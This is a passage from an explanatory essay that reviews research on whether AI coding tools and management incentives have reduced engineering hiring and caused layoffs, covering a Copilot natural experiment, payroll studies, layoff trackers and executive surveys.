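The executives had reasons for this. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) reports that eBay's shares fell 22% when its earnings for one quarter of 2004 were a penny below forecast. Most of the executives thought they were choosing the lesser evil, and Graham and colleagues accept that they may have been right, given how investors react. The total cost may still be large. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) concluded in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* that companies trying to hit their targets had destroyed more value than the high-profile frauds of the time.

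The survey suggests that willingness to sacrifice value goes well beyond MBAs. Among the companies surveyed, 36% had a chief executive with an MBA. Even if all of those were in the 78%, at least 42 of every 64 other companies (about two-thirds) were too. But only about one in ten of the people approached took part, and those who said they would sacrifice value might not do it. The respondents were also finance executives, many of whom may have had business training themselves.

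Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked for effects of this pressure on factory and warehouse floors. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, they matched official injury records from 2002 to 2011 to the earnings of 868 firms. They focused on firms that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because those firms are the most likely to have strained to meet it. About 1 worker in 24 at these firms had a recorded injury in a year, compared with 1 in 27 at the others. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimated that the injury rate was roughly 12% higher at the firms that just met or beat the forecast.

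At firms that narrowly met their forecasts, injuries were associated with heavier workloads and cuts to discretionary spending, which includes oversight and training. Company accounts don't list safety spending separately, so they don't show directly whether a firm cut it. Cuts to code review time are similarly hard to see. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raised insurance costs more, and at firms that depended on government contracts. In all of these settings, managers who neglect safety are likely to face earlier complaints or higher costs.

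The comparison can't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries. Scrutiny from investors may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, especially where unions and internal controls are weak. The two findings are compatible, since analysts may notice a poor safety record and still push managers to meet a forecast.

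### Does good management cut checking?

Management training can also improve checking. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen's *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007) scored manufacturers in four countries on 18 practices, such as how closely they tracked production and how they responded to problems. Firms with higher scores were more productive and profitable. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Bloom and other colleagues, reports a randomized trial at Indian textile plants. Consultants taught some of the plants practices such as recording defects and tracking stock, and productivity there rose by 17% in the first year, partly because quality improved.

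A software manager who kept similar records of what reviewers caught would have a much better idea of what a reviewer is worth. But Bloom and Van Reenen also give firms higher scores for setting targets and paying by results, which, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, can draw effort away from whatever the targets leave out. A business degree doesn't guarantee the useful practices, since Acemoglu and colleagues found no productivity gain under business managers.

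Founders who never finished university made some of the deepest staff cuts at technology companies. Jack Dorsey ordered Block to cut nearly half its staff, and Mark Zuckerberg announced about 21,000 job cuts at Meta in 2022 and 2023. Both men have written software, so they almost certainly knew what engineers do. Sundar Pichai, by contrast, has an MBA, and Google's engineers still approve the code that AI writes. These examples don't fit the saying, though so few cases prove little.

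A company's incentives probably matter more than its managers' degrees when it decides whether to keep the people who check its work. Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later, hire many MBAs, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that workers' earnings fall after these firms' buyouts. Yet UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which listed companies' safety records improved in the two years after private equity took them over. The new owners had no quarterly forecast to meet, and they expected a future buyer to inspect the safety record before paying.

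## Have firms that adopted coding tools reduced their engineering staff?

Up to the middle of 2025, companies that adopted AI coding tools mostly adjusted by hiring fewer junior engineers. There is little sign that they dismissed existing engineers. So the second claim in the chain, that managers respond to the gain in output by employing fewer engineers, seems partly right, although the best evidence concerns assistants rather than agents.

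Companies choose when to adopt AI tools, so comparing adopters with other companies doesn't establish whether the tools reduced staff. Early adopters were already larger and hiring faster. Technology hiring also fell sharply from 2022 onwards, at companies with and without the tools. A fair test needs companies that got the tools at different times for reasons unrelated to their staffing plans. Raymond and Dillon found such a reason in the dates of old software contracts.

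### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Before GitHub offered Copilot to large companies, it had spent more than ten years selling them a service for storing code and approving changes. Each customer meets GitHub's sales staff for a contract review, usually about once a year, to change the number of users or look at new products. Buying a new product is easier for a large company at a review than at any other time, because the lawyers, security specialists and purchasing staff who have to examine it are already working on the GitHub contract.

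Suppose two similar companies are both interested in Copilot when it launches in January 2023. One has its review in February and the other in November. The first will probably get Copilot sooner, only because of a review date set before the launch. If it then hires fewer engineers than the second, Copilot is the likely cause.

Raymond and Dillon had data on the review dates and Copilot purchases of 5,414 private firms headquartered in the Americas or Europe. These firms employ about 45 million people, including 38% of US programmers. The researchers tracked the firms' staff from January 2021 to June 2025 using records that Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, compiles mainly from LinkedIn profiles. In each month, they compared firms that had reached their first review since the launch with firms still waiting for theirs.

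A year after the review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than they would have been without it. They were also hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers, including software engineers, testers, and security and infrastructure specialists. That drop is barely statistically significant, with a margin of error running from less than 1% to about 14%. Most firms had their first review during 2023, so few unreviewed firms remained a year later for comparison.

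Raymond and Dillon checked whether the review itself lowers hiring, for example because companies set their budgets at the same time of year. They found no effect on hiring in the two quarters after reviews that took place before Copilot was available to companies. After the launch, hiring fell gradually, mostly in the third and fourth quarters after a review, whereas a budget cut would probably have lowered it at once. The same firms did not hire fewer accountants, which is evidence against a general freeze on hiring for office jobs.

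Firms with early reviews were also larger, because GitHub's sales staff had pursued the biggest accounts at the start of the year. Controlling for size and industry barely changed the results.

### How a 7.6% drop becomes 29%

The 7.6% drop is an average over all the firms that had a review. Out of 100 such firms, about 20 had Copilot a year later because of the review. The others would have bought it by then anyway or still had not bought it. If the review affects hiring only through Copilot, those 20 firms must account for the whole drop.

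Dividing 7.6% by 20% suggests that hiring at those firms fell by 38%, but Raymond and Dillon estimate 29%. The figures differ partly because dividing percentages is inaccurate when the changes are large. If the review had led only 5% of firms to adopt, the same calculation would give an impossible fall of 152%.

Raymond and Dillon therefore work with logarithms. For small changes, a change in the logarithm is almost the same as a percentage: 7.6% fewer hires is a change of −0.079. For large changes the two differ, and a fall of one half is −0.69. The more exact figure for adoption after twelve months is 19.3 points, so the calculation is

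−0.079 ÷ 0.193 = −0.41, and e^(−0.41) = 0.66.

Hiring at the firms that adopted because of the review was thus about 34% lower. The 29% comes from repeating the exercise with quarterly figures, which the researchers needed for their more detailed results because many firms hire nobody in a given role in a given month. Four quarters after a review, the change in hiring was −0.073 and the gain in adoption was 21.5 points:

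−0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.34, and e^(−0.34) = 0.71.

The average firm had been taking on about 55 technical workers a quarter, so a fall of 29% means about 39 instead.

This estimate is much less certain than the 7.6% figure because it combines the errors in two measurements. Its 95% interval runs from 61% fewer hires to 9% more. The best guess is a large drop, but the quarterly figures alone are also consistent with Copilot having no effect on hiring.

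### Did anyone lose a job?

Raymond and Dillon found no clear change in departures from firms, whether by layoff, dismissal or resignation. A year after the review, departures were 2.9% higher, which could easily be due to chance. They could rule out a rise of more than about 12%.

That limit is also an average over all reviewed firms. For the firms that adopted because of the review, the quarterly estimate is a 17% rise in departures, with an interval from a 28% fall to an 89% rise. So nobody has detected layoffs at these firms, but a fairly large number could have escaped notice. Dismissals could also have risen while resignations fell, which is quite likely when few other jobs are available.

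The number of technical workers did not clearly change either. It fell by an estimated 1.6%, roughly what one would expect from the drop in hiring. The average firm employed 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6% drop in hiring means 16 fewer hires in a year, or about 2% of the technical staff. Raymond and Dillon calculate that the gap would have to last about two years before their method could reliably detect it.

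Firms that had reached their review advertised about 14% fewer technical vacancies a year later, though this result is only marginally significant. The vacancies stayed open for about as long as before, so the firms seem to have wanted fewer people rather than had trouble finding them.

### Which engineers did firms stop hiring?

The firms mainly stopped hiring junior people whose job was to write code. To measure how much coding each job involved, Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read LinkedIn job descriptions for positions that began before Copilot's launch. Coding made up 47% of the duties described for software engineers, 15% for cybersecurity engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware.

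Seniority and the amount of coding in a role together predicted where hiring would fall, though neither did on its own. Estimated junior hiring fell in all four of the roles with the most coding and rose in all four with the least, while hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the roles with more coding, and the researchers estimate that adoption reduced this share to 52%.

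Firms that adopted coding tools because of the review are estimated to have hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers, with an interval that just includes zero. Hiring of experienced software engineers shows no clear change, but the interval is extremely wide, from 56% fewer to 64% more. The difference between junior and experienced hiring is much better established than either figure alone, because it compares people hired by the same firms for the same roles.

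Raymond and Dillon think that junior coding work is easier to hand over to an AI tool because it comes in separate tasks that someone else has already defined. An experienced engineer's coding is harder to separate from designing systems, judging what the business needs and answering for the result. Such an engineer might use Copilot for work that would once have gone to a junior colleague, and might also spend more time checking its output. Either would keep experienced engineers in demand even if the tool made each of them faster.

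Firms also became choosier about the experienced engineers they hired. After a review, new recruits averaged 1.3 more years since their first degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a master's or doctorate. Firms hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, but the number of these jobs they filled internally did not clearly change. This is mildly reassuring for code review, which depends partly on knowing the company's own systems.

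Raymond and Dillon found no sign that Copilot shifted hiring to cheaper engineers in India, where more than half the firms had technical staff in 2021 and 2022. The drop looked slightly larger in India than at home, although the Indian figures are too imprecise to support strong conclusions.

These results describe large, established firms using coding tools before agents spread widely. The average firm in the sample was 47 years old and had over 8,000 employees, and the records stop in June 2025. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. That gave the researchers access to the purchasing records, but it is also a reason for independent researchers to repeat the work. Still, Microsoft is unlikely to have wanted to find a large fall in junior hiring.

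The design also cannot separate the effect of Copilot itself from the effect of managers' expectations about it. A manager who believes that AI will soon write most of the code may leave a junior post empty even if the current tool saves little time.

### Have junior jobs fallen elsewhere?

Two other large studies, which identify the effect of AI in different ways, also find that junior jobs have suffered. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied 281,111 US firms in all industries. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its own work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, which was 3.7% of the firms but 16% of the staff.

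From 2015 to 2022, junior employment at the adopting firms moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms. It began to fall behind at the start of 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. As in Raymond and Dillon's results, the cause was slower hiring. Compared with junior employees at other firms, those at the adopting firms became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

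The timing of the decline is odd, because ChatGPT was only a few months old at the start of 2023 and many of the firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger count as adopters had not yet advertised for anybody to work with AI. The firms may have been reacting to something else that affected the same kind of firm, such as higher interest rates, but Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that junior jobs at adopters were more sensitive to interest rates. They also redid the comparison from the date of each firm's first advertisement. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after that date and was 8% lower after eight quarters, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

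Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that some of the fall in junior employment came from firms that hired less because they expected AI to do the work, before it had been shown to do it. A firm that expects to need fewer juniors in two years can avoid the cost and unpleasantness of dismissing them by not hiring them now. They point out that the fall may prove temporary if these firms expected too much of AI.

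In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use more recent records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month up to June 2026. They do not know which employers use AI, so they compare occupations, ranked by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Software development ranks near the top.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start, but they had 89, a shortfall of 19%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed jobs grew by about 10%. The difference again came from hiring, since young workers' departures fell at least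 as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They find that young workers' employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the difference to 9 points and makes it only marginally significant. This could mean either that AI is hurting graduate jobs in particular, because those are the jobs it can do, or that something else is hurting graduates.

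*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same researchers' summary of the new results, adds that their estimates are now more sensitive to the method of adjusting for each firm's overall hiring. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected an earlier version of this work, which had put the decline at 16%. They think AI did not cause the troubles that young workers are clearly having. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and hiring in the exposed occupations began to fall between those two events.

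That is a good objection to blaming AI for what happened in 2022, but it is less convincing for later years. The gap for young workers kept growing long after interest rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. It also persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computing jobs. This makes it harder to blame the slump in technology, but it also means that the 19% doesn't measure what happened to software engineers.

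### Why do some studies find growth?

Other researchers have found that companies take on more people after they adopt AI. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, studied 21,559 US firms that pay their bills through Ramp, a financial software company where two of the three researchers work. They could see each firm's monthly AI spending up to February 2026, and they counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month for three months in a row.

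The third of adopters that spent the most per employee had 10.2% more staff over the first two years than similar firms that adopted later. Their entry-level staff rose by 12%, and their engineering staff grew too. The other two-thirds of adopters showed no clear change. Even the top group spent fairly little, averaging $33.67 per employee a month at first, compared with $2.78 for the rest, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. A firm paying $34 a month per employee has much less reason to cut staff to cover its AI bill than one paying $50,000 a year per engineer.

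*What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), cites the 10% figure as evidence that AI is not destroying jobs. The brief mentions once that the heaviest spenders account for the growth, but elsewhere it presents the figure as the result for AI adopters in general, which makes the finding sound broader than it is.

The main difficulty is that companies about to grow may also be the ones that buy AI. A start-up that has just raised $20 million will probably hire people and buy them software in the same few months. Kharazian and colleagues found that adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing before they adopted. They tried to correct for this by comparing early adopters with later ones that went on to spend at a similar level, but firms still choose when to start. Their measure of heavy spending may make the problem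 worse. It divides a firm's AI spending in its first three months by its number of employees just before adoption, so a firm that hires quickly and buys a license for each newcomer will look like a heavy spender.

The hiring boom of 2021 and the slump that followed can make an AI tool appear to have cut hiring or created jobs when it did neither. Suppose a company has 100 engineers at the start of 2021 and loses 10 a year. It hires 30 in 2021, 20 in 2022 and 10 a year after that. In January 2023 it buys an AI tool that has no effect. The company has 120 engineers at the end of 2021 and 130 at the end of each later year. Average hiring falls from 25 a year in 2021 and 2022 to 10 a year after the purchase, a drop of 60%, while the average number of engineers at the end of the year rises from 125 to 130. A researcher who looked only at hiring could wrongly conclude that AI had sharply reduced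 it, and one who looked only at staff numbers could wrongly conclude that AI had created jobs.

Raymond and Dillon show that something like this happened at the firms in their own sample. They tried two common ways of measuring the effect of AI before turning to the contract dates:

| What they compared | Technical hiring | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms before and after they adopted Copilot | 5% lower | 2% higher |
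| Eventual adopters and other firms, before and after ChatGPT | 10% lower | 7% higher |
| Firms past their contract review and firms still waiting | 7.6% lower | no clear change |

In the first two methods, AI appears to reduce employment when measured by hires but increase it when measured by total staff. The firms that later bought Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021 and kept most of those people. The third method avoids much of this problem because firms with early and late reviews had been growing at similar rates.

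The studies may also disagree because companies do respond differently. Raymond and Dillon suggest that smaller and younger firms might react to cheaper software by making much more of it and hiring people to do so. In the earlier formula, these firms' elasticity could be above 1 while that of a 47-year-old bank or manufacturer is below 1. Ramp's customers lean toward technology firms, and when Kharazian and colleagues broke down growth by industry, they found it mostly in information businesses. Perhaps AI caused some of the 10%, but the study's method can't separate that part from growth that would have happened anyway.

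### How much of the slump is due to AI?

Most of the fall in technology hiring after 2022 probably had causes other than coding tools. At firms in Raymond and Dillon's sample that never bought Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff at the start of 2022 to 1.8% at the end of 2024. Across the whole sample, technical hiring fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon also estimate that Copilot reduced technical hiring by 29% at firms that adopted it because of a review, but the two figures match by coincidence.

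How much of this fall Copilot explains depends on which firms it affected. It would explain 10% if the average effect of having a review applied to every firm, and 19% if the 29% applied only to the share of adopters that a review would have swayed. If every adopter cut its hiring by as much as those firms did, it would explain 51%. Raymond and Dillon present these figures as illustrations. Other causes would include higher interest rates, a correction after firms hired too many people during the pandemic, a change in how the US taxes software research, and any effects of other AI tools.

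In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied the whole country using the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. They first calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of coders on its staff as it grew or shrank. The difference between that figure and the actual number shows how much coder employment changed for reasons other than the growth or decline of the industries coders work in.

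They found that even after this adjustment, the number of coders was still growing, but its annual growth rate was about 3 percentage points lower than before ChatGPT. Over three years, that would add up to roughly 9% fewer coders than on the old trend. The adjustment accounts for problems that affect a whole industry equally, but it can't separate the effect of AI from other things that affect coders in particular. For example, companies may well have hired too many coders during the pandemic. About 40% of coders work for firms that design and run computer systems for other businesses, so a study of technology giants would miss many of them.

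The venture capital firm SignalFire compares recent hiring with 2019, before the boom could distort the figures. IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard* reports that large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Apple, had cut their overall hiring by 25% since then. They had cut engineering hiring by only 11%, but hiring of new graduates by 65%. SignalFire's head of research, Asher Bantock, thinks engineering has held up better because companies have an endless backlog of software they want built. He may be right, but an 11% fall in hiring is not a sign of booming demand.

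The share of front-end engineers, who build the part of a program that users see, fell by about a quarter between early 2022 and early 2026. SignalFire thinks this is because engineers who work on the underlying systems can now produce the visible part with AI.

### Fewer engineers without a layoff

As Narayanan and Kapoor noted, ordinary turnover can shrink a team without layoffs, and the drop in hiring gives a rough estimate of how quickly. If the average firm in Raymond and Dillon's sample kept its technical hiring 29% lower for a year, it would hire about 62 fewer people, equal to 7.5% of its technical staff. In the earlier example of a team of 20 engineers, that is 1.5 people a year. The manager who wanted to go from 20 to 16 could do so in less than three years without layoffs, if the same number of people kept leaving and the team would otherwise have stayed the same size.

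Hiring fewer engineers shrinks a team more slowly than a layoff does, and it is less dangerous to code review at first. The people not hired would mostly be juniors, who probably do less of the reviewing, and the company would have time to notice if changes were waiting longer for approval. But experienced reviewers start as juniors, so the damage may come later.

Firms' reports also suggest small, gradual change. SIEPR reports that only 5% of firms in a US Census Bureau survey said AI had affected their employment, with as many gaining staff as losing them. Executives surveyed for the Atlanta Fed (2026) also saw little effect so far, but expected AI to reduce their headcount by an average of 1.2% over the next three years. These figures cover every kind of business, so they could hide a much larger cut in software teams.

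The evidence is thinner for the period since agents spread. ADP's payroll records run to June 2026 and still show that the gap for young workers comes from hiring rather than departures, but they don't identify which employers use agents. Ramp's records run to February 2026 and include spending on coding agents, but Kharazian and colleagues count it together with spending on chatbots and other AI services. SIEPR cites figures from the job site Indeed, published in July 2026, which show that vacancies for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the previous year. That would be surprising if companies were replacing engineers with agents on a large scale, though since 2025 some employers have announced large layoffs and given AI as the reason.

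Raymond and Dillon think agents may replace more of the work of juniors and begin to replace that of experienced engineers, who have so far been largely spared. But they also think companies may start hiring again if they stopped hiring juniors because they expected too much of AI, or if stopping leaves them short of senior engineers.

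## Are the layoffs blamed on AI caused by it?

An employer that blames a layoff on AI may mean that AI already does the work, or only that managers expect it to. It may also have cut jobs for another reason, such as a weak share price, and blamed AI because investors would like that explanation best. Announcements rarely separate these reasons, and one layoff can involve all of them.

If the tools raise each engineer's output by 25%, 16 engineers can do the work of the team of 20, and AI has replaced the four who leave. If the gain so far is only 5%, the company still needs 19 engineers. A manager who cuts the team to 16 anyway, because the tools keep getting better, is making an anticipatory cut, which leaves the team three people short until the gain reaches 25%. Another manager hired four engineers too many during the pandemic, dismisses them and says AI is the reason. This is AI-washing,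 which means blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes.

Layoffs made to fund spending on AI are harder to classify. AI is in some sense the cause, because the company would have kept those engineers if AI did not exist, but AI is not doing their work.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that AI-washing and real displacement were both happening, and that he did not know how much of each there was (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*). OpenAI sells the technology, so Altman had little reason to play down how many people it replaces.

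The anticipatory cuts come closest to the saying about the MBA, because the manager counts the savings before anyone knows how much of the tools' output people will have to check.

### What do the trackers count?

The figures newspapers quote most often come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) puts the total for January to November 2026 at 692,510, which is 41% lower than a year earlier. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of those cuts, or 21%, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. That is 160% more than in the same months of 2025, and it brings the number of cuts blamed on AI since 2023 to 214,218.

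These numbers count the reasons employers give for cuts, which employers don't have to prove. Technology companies, which accounted for most of the AI cuts until recently, announced 178,450 cuts of all kinds through November, about 25,000 more than a year before. If they made four in five of the AI cuts in both years, their AI cuts rose by about 70,000 and their cuts for all other reasons fell by about 45,000. Those other reasons may have become less pressing, but some companies probably blamed AI in 2026 for cuts they would have called restructuring in 2025.

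The tally also includes plans that will take years to carry out. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, more than any other industry, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. The company's plan therefore probably accounts for much of the 20,992 cuts that employers blamed on AI in November. Press accounts can present planned cuts as completed ones. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reported that employers "shed" 75,321 jobs during the month, although they had only announced those cuts.

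Other trackers use a broader definition. The *AI Layoffs Tracker* by Roger Lee, who runs the technology layoffs site Layoffs.fyi, includes any layoff that the company or the press attributed to AI. Some of these companies wanted to replace people with AI. Others wanted to fund AI investment or respond to disruption that AI had caused in their market, and neither of those reasons means that AI now does the work.

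The Irish Times (2026), reprinting a Financial Times article, describes several cuts that would be hard to describe as AI replacing workers. Oracle cut 21,000 jobs because it was investing more in AI. Atlassian, which makes software for engineering teams, said cutting 1,600 jobs would "self-fund further investment in AI". Autodesk also linked 1,000 job losses to its AI investment, but most were in sales.

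The trackers also don't count the junior engineers companies never hired, although the studies of Copilot and of payroll records found most of the effect in slower hiring. Lisa Simon, chief economist at Revelio Labs, told the newspaper that AI is enabling much of the decline in hiring, but that the big layoff announcements aren't very credible.

A rough check suggests that she is right about the announcements. Hoque, Davenport and Scade, in *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI reduced US job growth by about 16,000 a month over the past year, through slower hiring and layoffs together. The cuts blamed on AI in 2026 averaged about 13,000 a month. If AI had caused all of them, slower hiring would account for only about 3,000 a month. The two figures don't cover exactly the same months, but such a small share for slower hiring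 would contradict most of the evidence on hiring.

### What do executives say about their own cuts?

Many executives admit to cutting jobs in anticipation of AI. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives around the world and published the results in January 2026. Their paper, *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, argues that employers are cutting jobs because of what AI might soon do. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that, in anticipation of AI, 39% of respondents had made low to moderate headcount reductions, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they had actually put to use.

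Davenport and Srinivasan's full report concludes that job cuts made in anticipation of AI are "thirty times" as common as those from its actual use, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. That ratio seems to come from dividing 60% by 2%, but the 60% includes small cuts and the 2% covers only large ones. For large cuts alone, the ratio is 21 to 2, or about ten. This is still a big difference, though agents have improved a great deal since the survey, and the 2% is probably higher by now.

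The 60% is also hard to reconcile with the US Census Bureau survey, in which only 5% of firms said AI had affected their employment. The Census Bureau asks businesses of every size, most of which are small, while a global panel of executives probably comes from larger companies with more interest in AI. Both figures count companies rather than the jobs involved. A company that dismissed ten of its 5,000 employees could truthfully report a low reduction.

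The widely repeated claim that 44% of finance chiefs plan AI-related job cuts in 2026 misreads the research behind it. The claim appears in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026). For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 US finance executives in late 2025 on behalf of Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks. They asked an open-ended question about which roles and responsibilities AI would replace. Half of the executives said none, 6% were unsure, and 44% named at least one. An executive who wrote "data entry" is in the 44%, even if the company planned to give its clerks other work.

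Asked separately how much AI would change total employment, companies with at least 500 workers expected a fall of 0.7% in 2026, and smaller ones expected a slight rise. Baslandze and colleagues scaled the answers up to the whole economy and got a loss of 501,836 jobs, less than 0.4% of the workforce, with a margin of error from about 262,000 to 741,000. The "9x" in the headline compares this with the 55,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI in 2025. But the two numbers measure different things, because the half-million is a net change in employment, which can come from unfilled vacancies as well as layoffs.

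The finance chiefs expected cuts to fall mainly on routine clerical workers rather than engineers. They expected the clerical share of staff to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028, and the share of skilled technical workers to rise somewhat. Most of the technical growth would be at small companies, while the clerical cuts would be at large ones, so the average is weak evidence that engineering jobs at a large software company are safe.

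Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports that 99% of chief executives in a survey by the consulting firm Mercer expected AI and automation to bring "at least some" headcount reduction within two years. Almost any chief executive would agree with a statement that mild, because a plan to cut one job would be enough. Only 32% of the executives surveyed thought their organizations were good at combining people with AI.

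### Did the cuts pay off?

The advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025 at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion that were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions. The rate was nearly the same at companies with high returns on the technology as at those with modest or negative returns. Gartner's analyst Helen Poitevin concluded that layoffs may free up money in the budget but do not produce a return.

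The Gartner survey supports only the narrower conclusion that cutting staff is a poor way to tell successful users of AI from unsuccessful ones. It doesn't show that a particular cut lost money, and Gartner found no sign that companies that cut staff did worse. The comparison group is also small. If 80% of the 350 companies cut staff, only about 70 did not. The survey counts a company that cut 1% of its staff the same as one that cut 40%, and Poitevin told Angelo that many of the reductions were small and seemed to happen once.

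In February 2026, Careerminds, an outplacement firm like Challenger, Gray & Christmas, surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. More than three in four said their organization had laid off people because of technology such as AI. Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) reports that 54.6% felt the layoffs "weren't worth it" because the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected.

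Hoque and colleagues repeat the claim that 55% of HR leaders think their AI layoffs were not worthwhile. The claim comes from a survey of 600 people and is probably wrong in that form. Asked whether replacing people with automation had met expectations, only 12.3% of respondents said that the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. Another 66.1% said that automation had successfully replaced some of the roles, and 21.4% said that it had replaced all of them without trouble. These answers can't be right if more than half of the respondents thought the layoffs were a mistake. The 55% is rounded from 54.6%, a figure in a chart of reasons why layoffs fell short of expectations. It more likely means that about half of the people who saw a shortfall attributed it to oversight.

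The figure is still useful when read that way. Oversight was the most common complaint, ahead of lost skills and expertise at 32.9%. Companies had noticed the work AI took over more readily than the checking it created. But the respondents laid off people in many occupations, and Careerminds doesn't report on engineers separately.

Careerminds also overstates its own results on cost. It claims in a heading that 75% of organizations found that the layoffs cost more than they saved, but the figures below the heading are 30.9% that lost money once they had rehired people, 42.4% that broke even and 26.7% that saved money. The company sells software for planning layoffs better, so it benefits from bleak results. Even so, more than two-thirds of respondents said they had rehired for at least a quarter of the roles they had cut, and most companies that rehired did so within six months. So many would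 probably not have rehired if AI had taken over the work.

### Do layoffs cancel the productivity gain?

Mark Ma, who teaches business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, goes further in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), which Fortune republished in August. He calls AI layoffs a self-defeating strategy that "offsets any expected productivity increase". He and his colleagues combined millions of Glassdoor employee reviews with the financial reports, AI investments and layoff announcements of US public companies over five years. They also analyzed what managers said about AI in about 10,000 earnings calls. The project covers more than 3,200 firms, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*.

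Employees' comments about AI become much more negative after their company announces layoffs due to AI, and companies whose employees think well of AI tend to be more productive. Ma infers from these two findings that the layoffs lower productivity by turning employees against the tools. Managers' optimism about AI had no significant relation to productivity.

These steps don't establish that the gain disappears, though each is plausible. In an invented example, AI raises output per worker by 10%, a layoff lowers employees' opinion of AI by half a point on a five-point scale, and each one-point drop lowers productivity by 4%. The layoff then lowers productivity by 0.5 × 4%, or 2%, and the company keeps most of its gain. To cancel the gain, each one-point drop would have to lower productivity by 20%. Ma's article gives neither the size of the drop in opinion nor how much each point affects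 productivity.

Productivity may also affect opinion, since employees will probably like AI tools that work well and get more done with them. Opinion of AI has also been getting worse in general. Human Resources Director's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* reports that the positive share of Glassdoor reviews mentioning AI fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026. A before-and-after comparison would therefore show some decline in opinion even at a company that dismissed nobody, and Ma mentions no comparison with such companies.

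It is also unclear whether AI layoffs do more harm than ordinary ones. Glassdoor's *Layoffs cast a long shadow* found that words expressing anxiety appeared 67% more often in reviews in the first year of a layoff than before it, and 90% more often in the second. If layoffs of any kind cause this harm, a company can't avoid it by giving a different reason for them.

Ma offers the theory to explain why about 90% of executives say AI has not yet raised productivity at their company. Layoffs can't be the main explanation if only about one firm in 20 says AI has affected its employment at all. The Gartner survey is also mild evidence against the theory, because companies that cut staff should have reported worse returns if the cuts cancelled the gains. A direct test would compare the productivity of similar companies with and without AI layoffs over several years. Until then, Ma's evidence gives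 good reason to think that layoffs make employees less willing to use the tools, but only weak support for the claim that layoffs wipe out the benefit.

### Block

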